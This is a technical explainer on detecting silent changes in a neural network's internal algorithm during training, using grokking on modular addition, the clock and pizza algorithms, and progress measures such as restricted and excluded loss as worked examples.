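# Detecting a change of internal algorithm in a neural network, with and without a hypothesis about what it will be

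## What counts as an internal algorithm switch?

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, starting from random values. The network processes examples, a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output. They vary with the input even when the weights stay fixed.

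Accuracy and loss measure what a network computes but not how, since quite different procedures can give the same answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give the example of tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what somebody else believes. A person may pass such a test by reasoning about the other's beliefs, while a language model may pass by interpolating between patterns in its training data, and the scores alone cannot show which procedure was used.

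Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out a network's procedure by examining its internals. Researchers usually study circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that carry out some behaviour. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the components are mainly attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons that process each position separately. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it may widen as models grow.

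Here, an algorithm is the procedure a network uses to turn inputs into outputs, described at a stated level of detail. An algorithm switch is a change in that procedure between two checkpoints. The switch is silent if performance on the monitored data stays nearly the same. These definitions depend on the level of detail and the choice of data, and much of the difficulty in detecting switches comes from that dependence.

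### Grokking, the running example

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *n*, so 5 + 7 gives 0 when *n* is 12. A researcher trains a small network on some of the *n*² possible sums and holds back the rest as a test. The network soon answers the training sums correctly but does badly on the held-out ones, as if it had memorized the answers. Training continues even though training accuracy can't improve any further, and much later the network answers the held-out sums correctly too.

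This delayed generalisation is called grokking. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 2022 work by Alethea Power and co-workers. By the end, the network has a method that works for sums that were not in its training data. According to the account of earlier research in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), the network places the numbers around circles and adds angles.

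### Three cases of switch

Grokking belongs to the **held-out case** because the switch changes outputs on ordinary data that the network did not train on. Researchers would miss the switch only if they checked the training set alone, and they can easily avoid this by testing on fresh examples from the same source.

In the **unusual-input case**, fresh examples from the usual source do not help, because the old and new algorithms agree on nearly all of them. Murty and colleagues studied this with English grammar. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using sentences that fit two rules equally well: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ on a sentence like "the dog that is barking can swim", where the first gives a question starting with "is" and the second gives one starting with "can". Accuracy on ordinary sentences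 reached its ceiling early. Average accuracy on structurally new sentences was still below 40 percent when training would conventionally have stopped, but it reached about 80 percent with longer training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes this from classic grokking because the network replaces one general rule with another, whereas in classic grokking it replaces memorisation.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined such a replacement in the network's components. They trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then a query character from the same class as one of them. The network could copy the matching example's label, which is in-context learning, or it could recall the label for the query's class from its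 weights and find that label in the sequence. Both strategies succeed on the training sequences, so the researchers told them apart by swapping the two labels, which made copying and recall give opposite answers.

The network at first copied on the swapped sequences. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, copying and recall coexisted as the balance shifted to recall. Most of the change happened in the first layer, whose attention heads went from attending to the previous item to attending to the current one. When the researchers transplanted the second layer's final weights into checkpoints from after the initial flat stretch of training, the network's behaviour hardly changed.

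Such a switch can happen while the loss is still falling. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that the training loss kept falling as recall from weights replaced in-context learning. The pattern also appears outside toy networks. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that the language model MultiBERT relied on a word's position to infer its part of speech earlier in training, and on the word's identity later.

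The **same-output case**, in which the old and new algorithms give the same answer on every input, is the hardest. For example, one way to check whether a list of *n* whole numbers between 1 and *n* is a permutation, meaning that every number appears exactly once, is to sort it and compare it with 1, 2, …, *n*. Another is to count repeats, since a list of this length with no repeats must contain every number. If a network switched from perfect sorting to perfect counting, no test of its answers could reveal the change. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses this task to make networks whose algorithms are known, though they score 96 percent or better and so only approximate the perfect algorithms.

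*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example. It constructs a small network with feedback between its units and a one-way chain without feedback that have identical output probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Telling mechanisms apart when their outputs are the same therefore requires access to the inside. With that access it can be quite easy, at least for somebody who already knows the two candidates.

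### Levels of description

Whether a network has switched algorithms depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. A description at the level of weights is too fine to be of much use, because training constantly changes the weights and every checkpoint would count as a new algorithm.

One level up, at the level of components, He et al. measure the size of a circuit by intervention. They replace the activations of a set of components with those that a different input would produce, and check whether the output changes to match that input. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set for which this happens more often than a chosen threshold. They trained 30 small networks to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy, yet at a threshold of 90 percent the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen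 and four in one. Circuit size also changed during training. In one network it fell from four to three between neighbouring checkpoints, while at most one of the 64 possible sequences changed from wrong to right. In a language model, at a threshold of 95 percent, it went from two attention heads to three and back over the second half of training.

That is a switch at the level of components, but perhaps not at the level of procedure. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, using one copying task and varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. Even repeated extractions under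 the same conditions gave different circuits, so a detector that compared circuits could report a switch when comparing a checkpoint with itself.

Makou and colleagues' methods did detect a real difference in small transformers that they had trained to follow two separate rules. This makes their negative result more credible, though the tests could miss very small effects. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for its own circuits, which were not interchangeable in a functional test. A structural difference is a reason to run a functional test, but on its own it is weak evidence of an algorithm switch.

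Modular addition is an example at the higher levels of representations and abstract procedures. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argued that networks learn two distinct algorithms for this task. Both place the numbers on a circle. "Clock" networks add the angles, which requires multiplication. "Pizza" networks average the two points to get a point inside the circle, then work out the answer from its direction.

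McCracken and colleagues replied that these are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, just as breadth-first search is the same algorithm whether the program keeps its list in a queue or a linked list. On their account, a network uses waves of several frequencies, each wave narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the answer is the one candidate in every group. The Chinese Remainder Theorem works in a similar way. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10.

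Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined trained networks that the 2023 work had released. The inputs to the neurons formed the same flat disc in the "clock" network as in the "pizza" one, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 percent of the variance. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. If they are right, the dispute was partly about the facts and only partly about the choice of level. The two 2025 papers share most of their authors, so the case for a single algorithm depends heavily on one group's methods. An alarm for a change from clock to pizza would be correct by the 2023 account but false by both later ones.

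A study has to choose a level of description between a network's weights and its input-output behavior, and state it. If the standard is the weights, any change to them counts as a switch. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level of description is allowed, any two networks with the same outputs count as running the same algorithm, because "input goes in, answer comes out" describes both. That would rule out by definition a switch that leaves the outputs unchanged.

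### Several explanations at one level

Fixing the level does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every sub-network on its own, and they found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they listed the consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates and found about 536 on average, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

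All of these explanations are at the level of logic gates. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

A researcher can find algorithm A in one checkpoint and algorithm B in the next even though both explanations fit both checkpoints. Finding that a new explanation fits is therefore weak evidence of a switch. Finding that the old explanation no longer fits, using the same test as before, is better evidence.

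It is less clear how far the problem extends to large networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Detectors with and without a hypothesis

A hypothesis-driven detector is a measurement built from a prior description of the algorithm it is meant to detect. The clearest example is a progress measure for modular addition, which tracks how much of the known trigonometric method the network has formed. A hypothesis-free detector needs no description of the old algorithm or the new one. Many useful measurements fall between these two extremes.

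To use swapped labels, as Singh and colleagues do, a researcher must know the two strategies in advance, but not the circuits behind them. Murty and colleagues score how closely a network's computation resembles a tree, which assumes that trees matter for grammar but leaves open which tree the network uses. Circuit size, as He and colleagues define it, assumes a variable that the task depends on, but nothing about what the components do with it. Sun and Toneva come close to needing no hypothesis. They compare two networks, along with altered versions of each, by how well the activations of one map onto those of the other, and they never describe either algorithm.

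Even there, somebody has to make choices, and each choice is a guess about where a switch would show:

- **Inputs.** A comparison of outputs on ordinary sentences would have missed the change of grammatical rule that Murty and colleagues found.
- **Layer.** In the network of Singh and colleagues, a detector confined to the second layer's weights could easily have missed the move from copying to recall.
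- **Metric.** *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs gave completely conflicting verdicts on the same neurons.
- **Threshold.** He and colleagues compared five language models that differed only in their random starting point. All needed two attention heads at a threshold of 90 percent, but at 95 percent some needed three.
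- **Checkpoints.** The circuit that went from two heads to three and back would look unchanged to anyone who compared only the start and end of that stretch.

A hypothesis-free detector requires no hypothesis about the algorithm, but it still depends on an assumption about what kind of change matters. It can therefore miss an unforeseen switch that involves a different kind of change.

### False positives and false negatives

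A detector's error rate is defined only once a level of description for the algorithm has been chosen. A false positive is an alarm when the algorithm has not changed at that level, and a false negative is the absence of an alarm when it has. Suppose that a network goes from sorting a list in ascending order to sorting it in descending order, and a detector raises an alarm. This is a false positive for a researcher who distinguishes only sorting from counting, but a correct detection for one who cares about the steps of the sort.

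The false-positive rate is the share of comparisons without a switch that set off the alarm. Measuring it requires negative controls, which are training periods or pairs of models known to contain no switch. The false-negative rate is the share of real switches that don't set off the alarm, and measuring it requires switches already confirmed by other means. Gradual changes complicate both measurements. In the network of Singh and colleagues, copying and recall coexisted for a time, with no single moment when one replaced the other. Researchers would have to decide how far the balance must shift before a missing alarm counts as a false negative.

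Sampling also introduces errors. He and colleagues examined the common practice of estimating a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and drawing a conclusion directly from the estimate. Anyone following this practice would accept claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts, and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. Those figures are for claims about a single network, but a detector that compares circuit sizes at two checkpoints relies on two such estimates, and near the threshold, noise in either one is enough to trigger an alarm.

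## How does a progress measure follow a known algorithm?

Modular addition suits a hypothesis-driven detector because researchers know the final algorithm well enough to measure how far it has formed in earlier checkpoints. The term "progress measure" comes from work on a different task, where the measure did not require a description of the final algorithm.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

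Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity, a task in which the network receives a string of *n* bits and must output whether the number of ones at *k* particular positions is odd or even. The network isn't told which positions matter. Its error stays near 50 percent, the rate for random guessing, for most of training and then falls quickly to zero.

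Barak and colleagues argue that the weights attached to the relevant positions receive a slightly different push from the first update. These weights grow steadily, and the error falls only once they are large enough. If training instead searched at random for the right positions, some runs should finish very early, but none did in a million trials. The researchers also plotted the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. The curve showed gradual progress during the plateau, and it looked different when the network trained on pure noise.

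Under one definition, a progress measure is a single number, computed from the state of training, that predicts how long training will take to succeed. Weight movement fits this definition, but it doesn't show which positions are relevant or how the network uses them, so it can't identify the algorithm that is forming.

### The Fourier algorithm

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first worked out what a fully trained network computes, then built their measures from that description.

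Their network was a single-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. It learned to add two numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30 percent of them. Each update used all the training pairs, so one epoch (a pass through the training data) was one update. Training also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and so favours solutions with small weights. The network grokked, with test accuracy rising to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs.

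The network gives every possible answer *c* a score, called a logit, and its answer is the one with the highest score. According to Nanda and colleagues, it computes the scores like this:

1. It places each input number on a circle. The number *a* becomes the pair cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
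2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each candidate *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer.
4. It repeats the calculation at several frequencies and adds the results.

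The circle takes care of the remainder, because going all the way round brings a number back to where it started.

Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. Take 3 + 5, which is 8 and so leaves a remainder of 1. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Their angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The identities give the same result: the cosine of the sum is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees. The candidates then score as follows:

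| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score at *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With a single frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next best. Adding a second frequency increases the gap to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score close to the right one are different at each frequency. The effect matters more with 113 candidates. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

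### Finding the key frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the network's embedding, the table of weights that turns each input number into a list of internal values. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies possible modulo 113 had more than a negligible size. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of these, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

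Several checks supported the description. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, captured nearly all of the map from neurons to scores. A weighted sum of the five terms cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) explained 95 percent of the variation in the scores themselves. (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed how the network carries out step 2.)

The strongest evidence came from ablation, which means deleting part of a computation to see what depends on it. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting every wave in the scores except those at the key frequencies lowered the loss to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, so the deleted waves had been slightly worsening performance. Removing the ten key directions from the neurons' activations instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

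### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two measures computable at any checkpoint. For each candidate answer, the network's scores on all pairs form a 113-by-113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform expresses this table as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*.

**Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything except a constant term and the waves at the Fourier algorithm's key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with that algorithm alone. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do there without the algorithm.

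Excluded loss works because deleting the few frequencies that the Fourier algorithm uses ruins training answers that come from the algorithm but hardly affects memorised ones. A memorised answer to one pair is like a spike in one cell of the table, and the Fourier transform of a spike contains small amounts of every frequency. As the algorithm takes over from memorisation, restricted loss should therefore fall and excluded loss should rise.

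Both did, and Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | stays low | drops suddenly |

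During circuit formation, the ordinary losses barely changed for 8,000 epochs. Over that time, the network was changing how it answered even the training pairs. This was a silent switch on those pairs, because the network had answered them correctly all along.

Test loss dropped late because, until then, the memorised part of the network added noise to its answers on new pairs. The Fourier algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised part once the algorithm was complete. Barez and colleagues describe a related account in which the two circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. That account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

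The same pattern appeared in four more runs from different random starting points. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed between runs. For example, one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. All the runs finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay. It never generalised, and its excluded loss did not rise. This is a useful negative control, although they show only one such run.

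### How early do the measures move?

Restricted and excluded loss gave a long lead on modular addition, but the lead can be shorter on other tasks. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted restricted loss to parity matching, in which a network decides whether two whole numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. In their example run, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 but did not reach 95 percent test accuracy until about epoch 9,600.

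Lin and Wang found that the network had reorganised much earlier, which restricted loss had not detected. They briefly raised or lowered weight decay, restored it, and recorded when the network generalised. Before about epoch 5,000, the size of the change had no consistent effect. After about epoch 5,500, larger increases made the network generalise sooner and larger decreases made it generalise later. However, the method needed 3,310 branches of training for that one run, each continued until it generalised or ran out of time.

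*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the waves in the weights of a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23. In the network's final solution, the phase of each neuron's output weights (how far their wave is shifted along) is twice that of its input weights. One measure tracks how far each neuron is from this relation, and another tracks how strongly it concentrates on a single frequency.

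They found memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, with a turning point near step 10,000. Test loss dropped sharply in the first stage of generalisation, while the weights were still growing overall. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights were already shrinking during circuit formation, and shrank faster when test loss dropped. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different networks and settings, but they mean that a detector cannot rely on the three phases always following the same pattern.

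When the change appears to happen also depends on the coordinates in which researchers look for the algorithm. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, the numbers from 1 to 6 are all powers of 3, in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two of them adds their exponents, so a network can multiply by rotating around a circle on which the numbers appear in that order. A Fourier transform over the usual order 1, 2, 3, … would obscure this pattern.

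*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) tested 60 networks and found that structure is detectable earlier in suitable coordinates. For two of the three primes tested, it appeared while the network was still memorising. An earlier version of the paper treated the late signal in ordinary coordinates as a peculiarity of multiplication and claimed that the Fourier signal on modular addition causes grokking, but the current version drops both claims. Restricted loss also depends on the choice of coordinates, so a late fall could mean either that the algorithm formed late or that researchers looked for it in unsuitable coordinates.

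### Looking at features instead of frequencies

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) use two measures that don't require a list of key frequencies. They also study networks that answer every training pair correctly but with limited confidence, so the training loss plateaus well above zero. This could easily mislead an observer into thinking that learning had stalled before it was complete.

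In the main experiment, networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons learned addition modulo 31 from 768 of the 961 possible pairs. The researchers used earlier runs to choose a stretch of training, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, and fixed it before starting 20 new runs. Over that stretch, the training loss varied by less than 8 percent in every new run. The networks answered every training example correctly throughout, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4 percent.

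The **Fourier fraction** measures how much of the hidden neurons' activity depends only on the sum *a* + *b*. The researchers record each neuron's activation on all 961 pairs and average it over pairs with the same sum. The fraction is the share of the total variation that these averages account for. A neuron that responds only to the sum would score 1, and one that responds only to *a* would score 0, because every value of *a* occurs equally often at each sum. The measure is called the Fourier fraction because any function of the sum is a constant plus a combination of the waves cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)).

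Over the chosen stretch, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. This rise is larger than it seems, since the fraction would be only 0.4 even in one kind of theoretically ideal network. That is because neurons that compute the sum also produce by-products that depend on *a* − *b*, 2*a* and 2*b*. But the fraction can also rise just because other activity shrinks, even if the activity that depends on the sum doesn't grow.

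The other measure is a **train-only refit**, which tests whether the hidden features are already good enough to give the right answers. At a checkpoint, the researchers leave the hidden layer alone, fit a new output layer to its activations using only the training pairs, and test that layer on held-out pairs. The original network continues training with its own output layer, so the test does not affect it. In all 20 runs, the refit had reached 90 percent accuracy by update 6,500. The networks themselves reached 90 percent between updates 9,631 and 11,665, so the features were good enough more than 3,000 updates before the networks made full use of them.

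The refit is nearly hypothesis-free, since it needs the right answers but no account of how to compute them. It worked less well in a one-layer transformer adding modulo 113, where it lagged behind the network in all ten runs, by a median of 1,200 updates when measured at 50 percent accuracy. The refit treated all 56 frequencies alike, while the transformer's features used only 7 to 13 of them at that point. The refit gave early warning again, by a median of 700 updates, only after Kumar and Sankaranarayanan added some knowledge of the algorithm by limiting it to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data.

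In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) similarly compare a freshly fitted output layer with the network's own. For modular addition, sparse parity and permutation composition, they find that features improve gradually before grokking. They also use the comparison to show that in an earlier example of apparent grokking, on images of handwritten digits, an unusual training setup had first degraded the features, which made the later improvement look like delayed learning.

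Kumar and Sankaranarayanan show that features can change a great deal while the loss stays flat, but not that this is typical. Their training procedure takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss barely changes. The results also depended on careful tuning. Under a stricter test, nine of ten networks with one hidden layer passed when the modulus was 23, four of ten when it was 31, and none when it was 47, 61 or 101. With three to five hidden layers, at least 38 of 40 passed when the modulus was 31. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that held-out accuracy can rise from zero to 100 percent while the loss stays nearly flat, but only from specially constructed starting weights.

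### Extracting an algorithm that the network does not yet use

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) rebuilds the algorithm from the weights of networks that fail at the task. The networks have one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learn addition modulo 97 from 30 percent of the pairs. After training, each neuron's weights for *a*, weights for *b* and output weights mostly follow waves of the same frequency. In successful networks, the phase of the output wave equals the sum of the phases of the two input waves. This matches the doubled phase that He, Wang and colleagues found, because their network treats the two inputs identically and so gives them equal phases.

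The extraction reads a frequency and three phases from each neuron. It then discards the actual weights and builds a new network from perfect waves with those frequencies and phases, using square waves for the inputs and cosine waves for the outputs. All the waves have the same height.

Swaroop trained some networks on data in which 30 percent of the labels were wrong. At the end of training they got 0.40 percent of held-out pairs right, which is worse than guessing, but the idealised networks built from them scored 95.8 percent. The method also worked on networks trained on clean data, right after they had memorised their training pairs. Those networks scored zero on held-out pairs, and their idealised versions scored 85.2 percent.

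The extraction itself supplies only part of the algorithm, the shape of the waves. The relation between their phases must come from the trained network, because the same procedure did no better than guessing when it started from random weights. That test was needed because Swaroop shows that ideal networks with suitably related phases can add almost perfectly without any training.

A successful extraction doesn't show that the network was already using the algorithm, because giving every wave the same height can turn a faint pattern into a strong one. When Swaroop kept the heights and offsets that the networks had learned, accuracy at the moment of memorisation fell to between 37 and 63 percent. The networks with wrong labels never relied on the algorithm for their held-out answers. An alarm triggered by successful extraction could therefore give false positives. Excluded loss is a better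 guide, because it measures how much the network's own training answers depend on the key frequencies.

The extraction can also miss a working solution. Networks with a different activation function, tanh, reached 99.6 percent accuracy, but their idealised versions reached only about 1 percent. The phases in these networks followed a slightly different relation, with some output waves shifted by half a cycle, which the template did not allow for.

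### What researchers must know beforehand

These measures need different amounts of prior knowledge:

| Measure | Knowledge needed | Needs the finished network? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | The Fourier algorithm and this network's key frequencies | Yes |
| Fourier fraction | That the answer depends only on *a* + *b* | No |
| Train-only refit | The right answers, and in the transformer also that a few frequencies matter most | No |
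| Extracted phases | That each neuron uses one frequency, and what shape its waves should take | No |

Restricted and excluded loss require the finished network because they depend on key frequencies that vary from run to run. Nanda and colleagues read these frequencies from the final weights and then applied the measures to earlier checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically build progress measures this way, analysing the completed mechanism and then applying the measure retroactively. Such a measure can date a switch that has already happened, but it cannot detect one while training is still under way.

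Nanda and colleagues mention a way to track excluded loss without knowing in advance which frequencies the network will choose. At each checkpoint, one can delete each of the 56 frequencies in turn and take the largest excluded loss that results. The curves look broadly similar to those computed with the known frequencies. The researcher still has to know that the network will rely on a few frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to establish this for one small network on one task.

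Even when the right frequencies are known, the two losses do not predict when test accuracy will jump. Under Barak and colleagues' definition, a progress measure must predict when training will succeed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to do this, because they do not know how far the algorithm must develop before the network's performance changes.

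## What does a progress measure show when the new algorithm is unexpected?

Restricted and excluded loss track waves at a network's key frequencies, so they can detect a new algorithm only if it changes those waves. Modular addition is a good test of this limit because researchers later described a second algorithm for it that uses the same frequencies.

### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al.) compares two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One has ordinary attention, and the other has attention fixed to always give both inputs equal weight. Both networks place the numbers on circles, but the second has no attention mechanism that can multiply coordinates, which the clock algorithm must do.

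The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two inputs' points instead. At frequency *k*, with *w* = 2π*k*/*n*, the midpoint is cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) times the point (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)). The midpoint's direction therefore gives half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are.

The network still has to double the angle and handle midpoints that land on the opposite side of the centre, where the first cosine is negative. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Ordinary neurons can compute absolute values easily.

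For each candidate answer *c*, the two algorithms then give these scores:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 again, with *k* = 1. The clock gives the right answer, 1, a score of 1.00 and the runners-up 0.62. The pizza multiplies every score by |cos(51.4°)|, or 0.62, so the right answer gets 0.62 and the runners-up 0.39. The clock's lead is the same for every pair of inputs, while the pizza's lead depends on their difference:

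| Sum with remainder 1 | Pizza's extra factor | Clock's lead | Pizza's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0 + 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 + 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The pizza algorithm does badly on 2 + 6 because those numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, which puts their midpoint near the centre. Another frequency can compensate, since the factor for 2 + 6 is 0.90 at *k* = 2. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their pizza network, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

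A measure that checked only whether the embedding consists of a few clean waves could not distinguish these networks. Both scored about 0.998 on a scale where 1 means perfect waves.

Restricted loss is computed from the scores instead, after deleting everything except the waves in *a* + *b* that the clock would produce, but the formulas suggest that it could also stay level. The pizza's extra factor averages about 0.64 over all differences between the inputs, so the deletion turns the pizza's scores into the clock's scores at 64 percent of their size. If the network's scores had meanwhile grown by 57 percent, restricted loss would be the same before and after the change. Excluded loss might move, because deleting those waves would leave the part of the pizza pattern that varies with *a* − *b*. This miss is predicted rather than observed, because Zhong and colleagues compared separate finished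 networks, not checkpoints of one network.

### Two measures that separate them

**Gradient symmetricity** compares the effects of changing the two inputs. The gradient of a score with respect to an input's embedding is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the score fastest. The pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the two gradients are equal. The clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. In an ideal clock with a single frequency, the two gradients differ by an angle of *w*(*a*−*b*), which is about 103 degrees for 3 and 5 modulo 7.

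The measure is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over a random sample of inputs and answers. It is 1 when the gradients always point the same way, and it was 0.99 for the pizza network and 0.33 for the clock network.

To calculate **distance irrelevance**, the researchers group the input pairs by *a* − *b*, find the standard deviation of the right answer's score within each group, and average these. They then divide that average by the score's standard deviation over all pairs. A result near 0 means the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

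Distance irrelevance tests for a specific signature of the pizza algorithm, while gradient symmetricity can rule out the clock algorithm without a description of what replaced it. Zhong and colleagues first used the symmetric gradients and the pattern of the scores to show that the fixed-attention network departs from the clock, then proposed the pizza to explain the difference.

They also trained networks with attention at intermediate strengths. Networks tended to learn the pizza when attention was weak and the clock when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to favour the clock. Some networks may use the clock at certain frequencies and the pizza at others, in which case a single average for the whole network would hide the mixture.

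### The dispute over group composition

A second case concerns two explanations of what seemed to be the same algorithm. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo *n* form a group under addition. So do the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the result of combining two shuffles. These networks grok, as networks trained on modular addition do.

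Chughtai, Chan and Nanda explained them with representation theory in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. An irreducible representation does not split into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate *c*. Each candidate's score is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when *c* is the right answer. The clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

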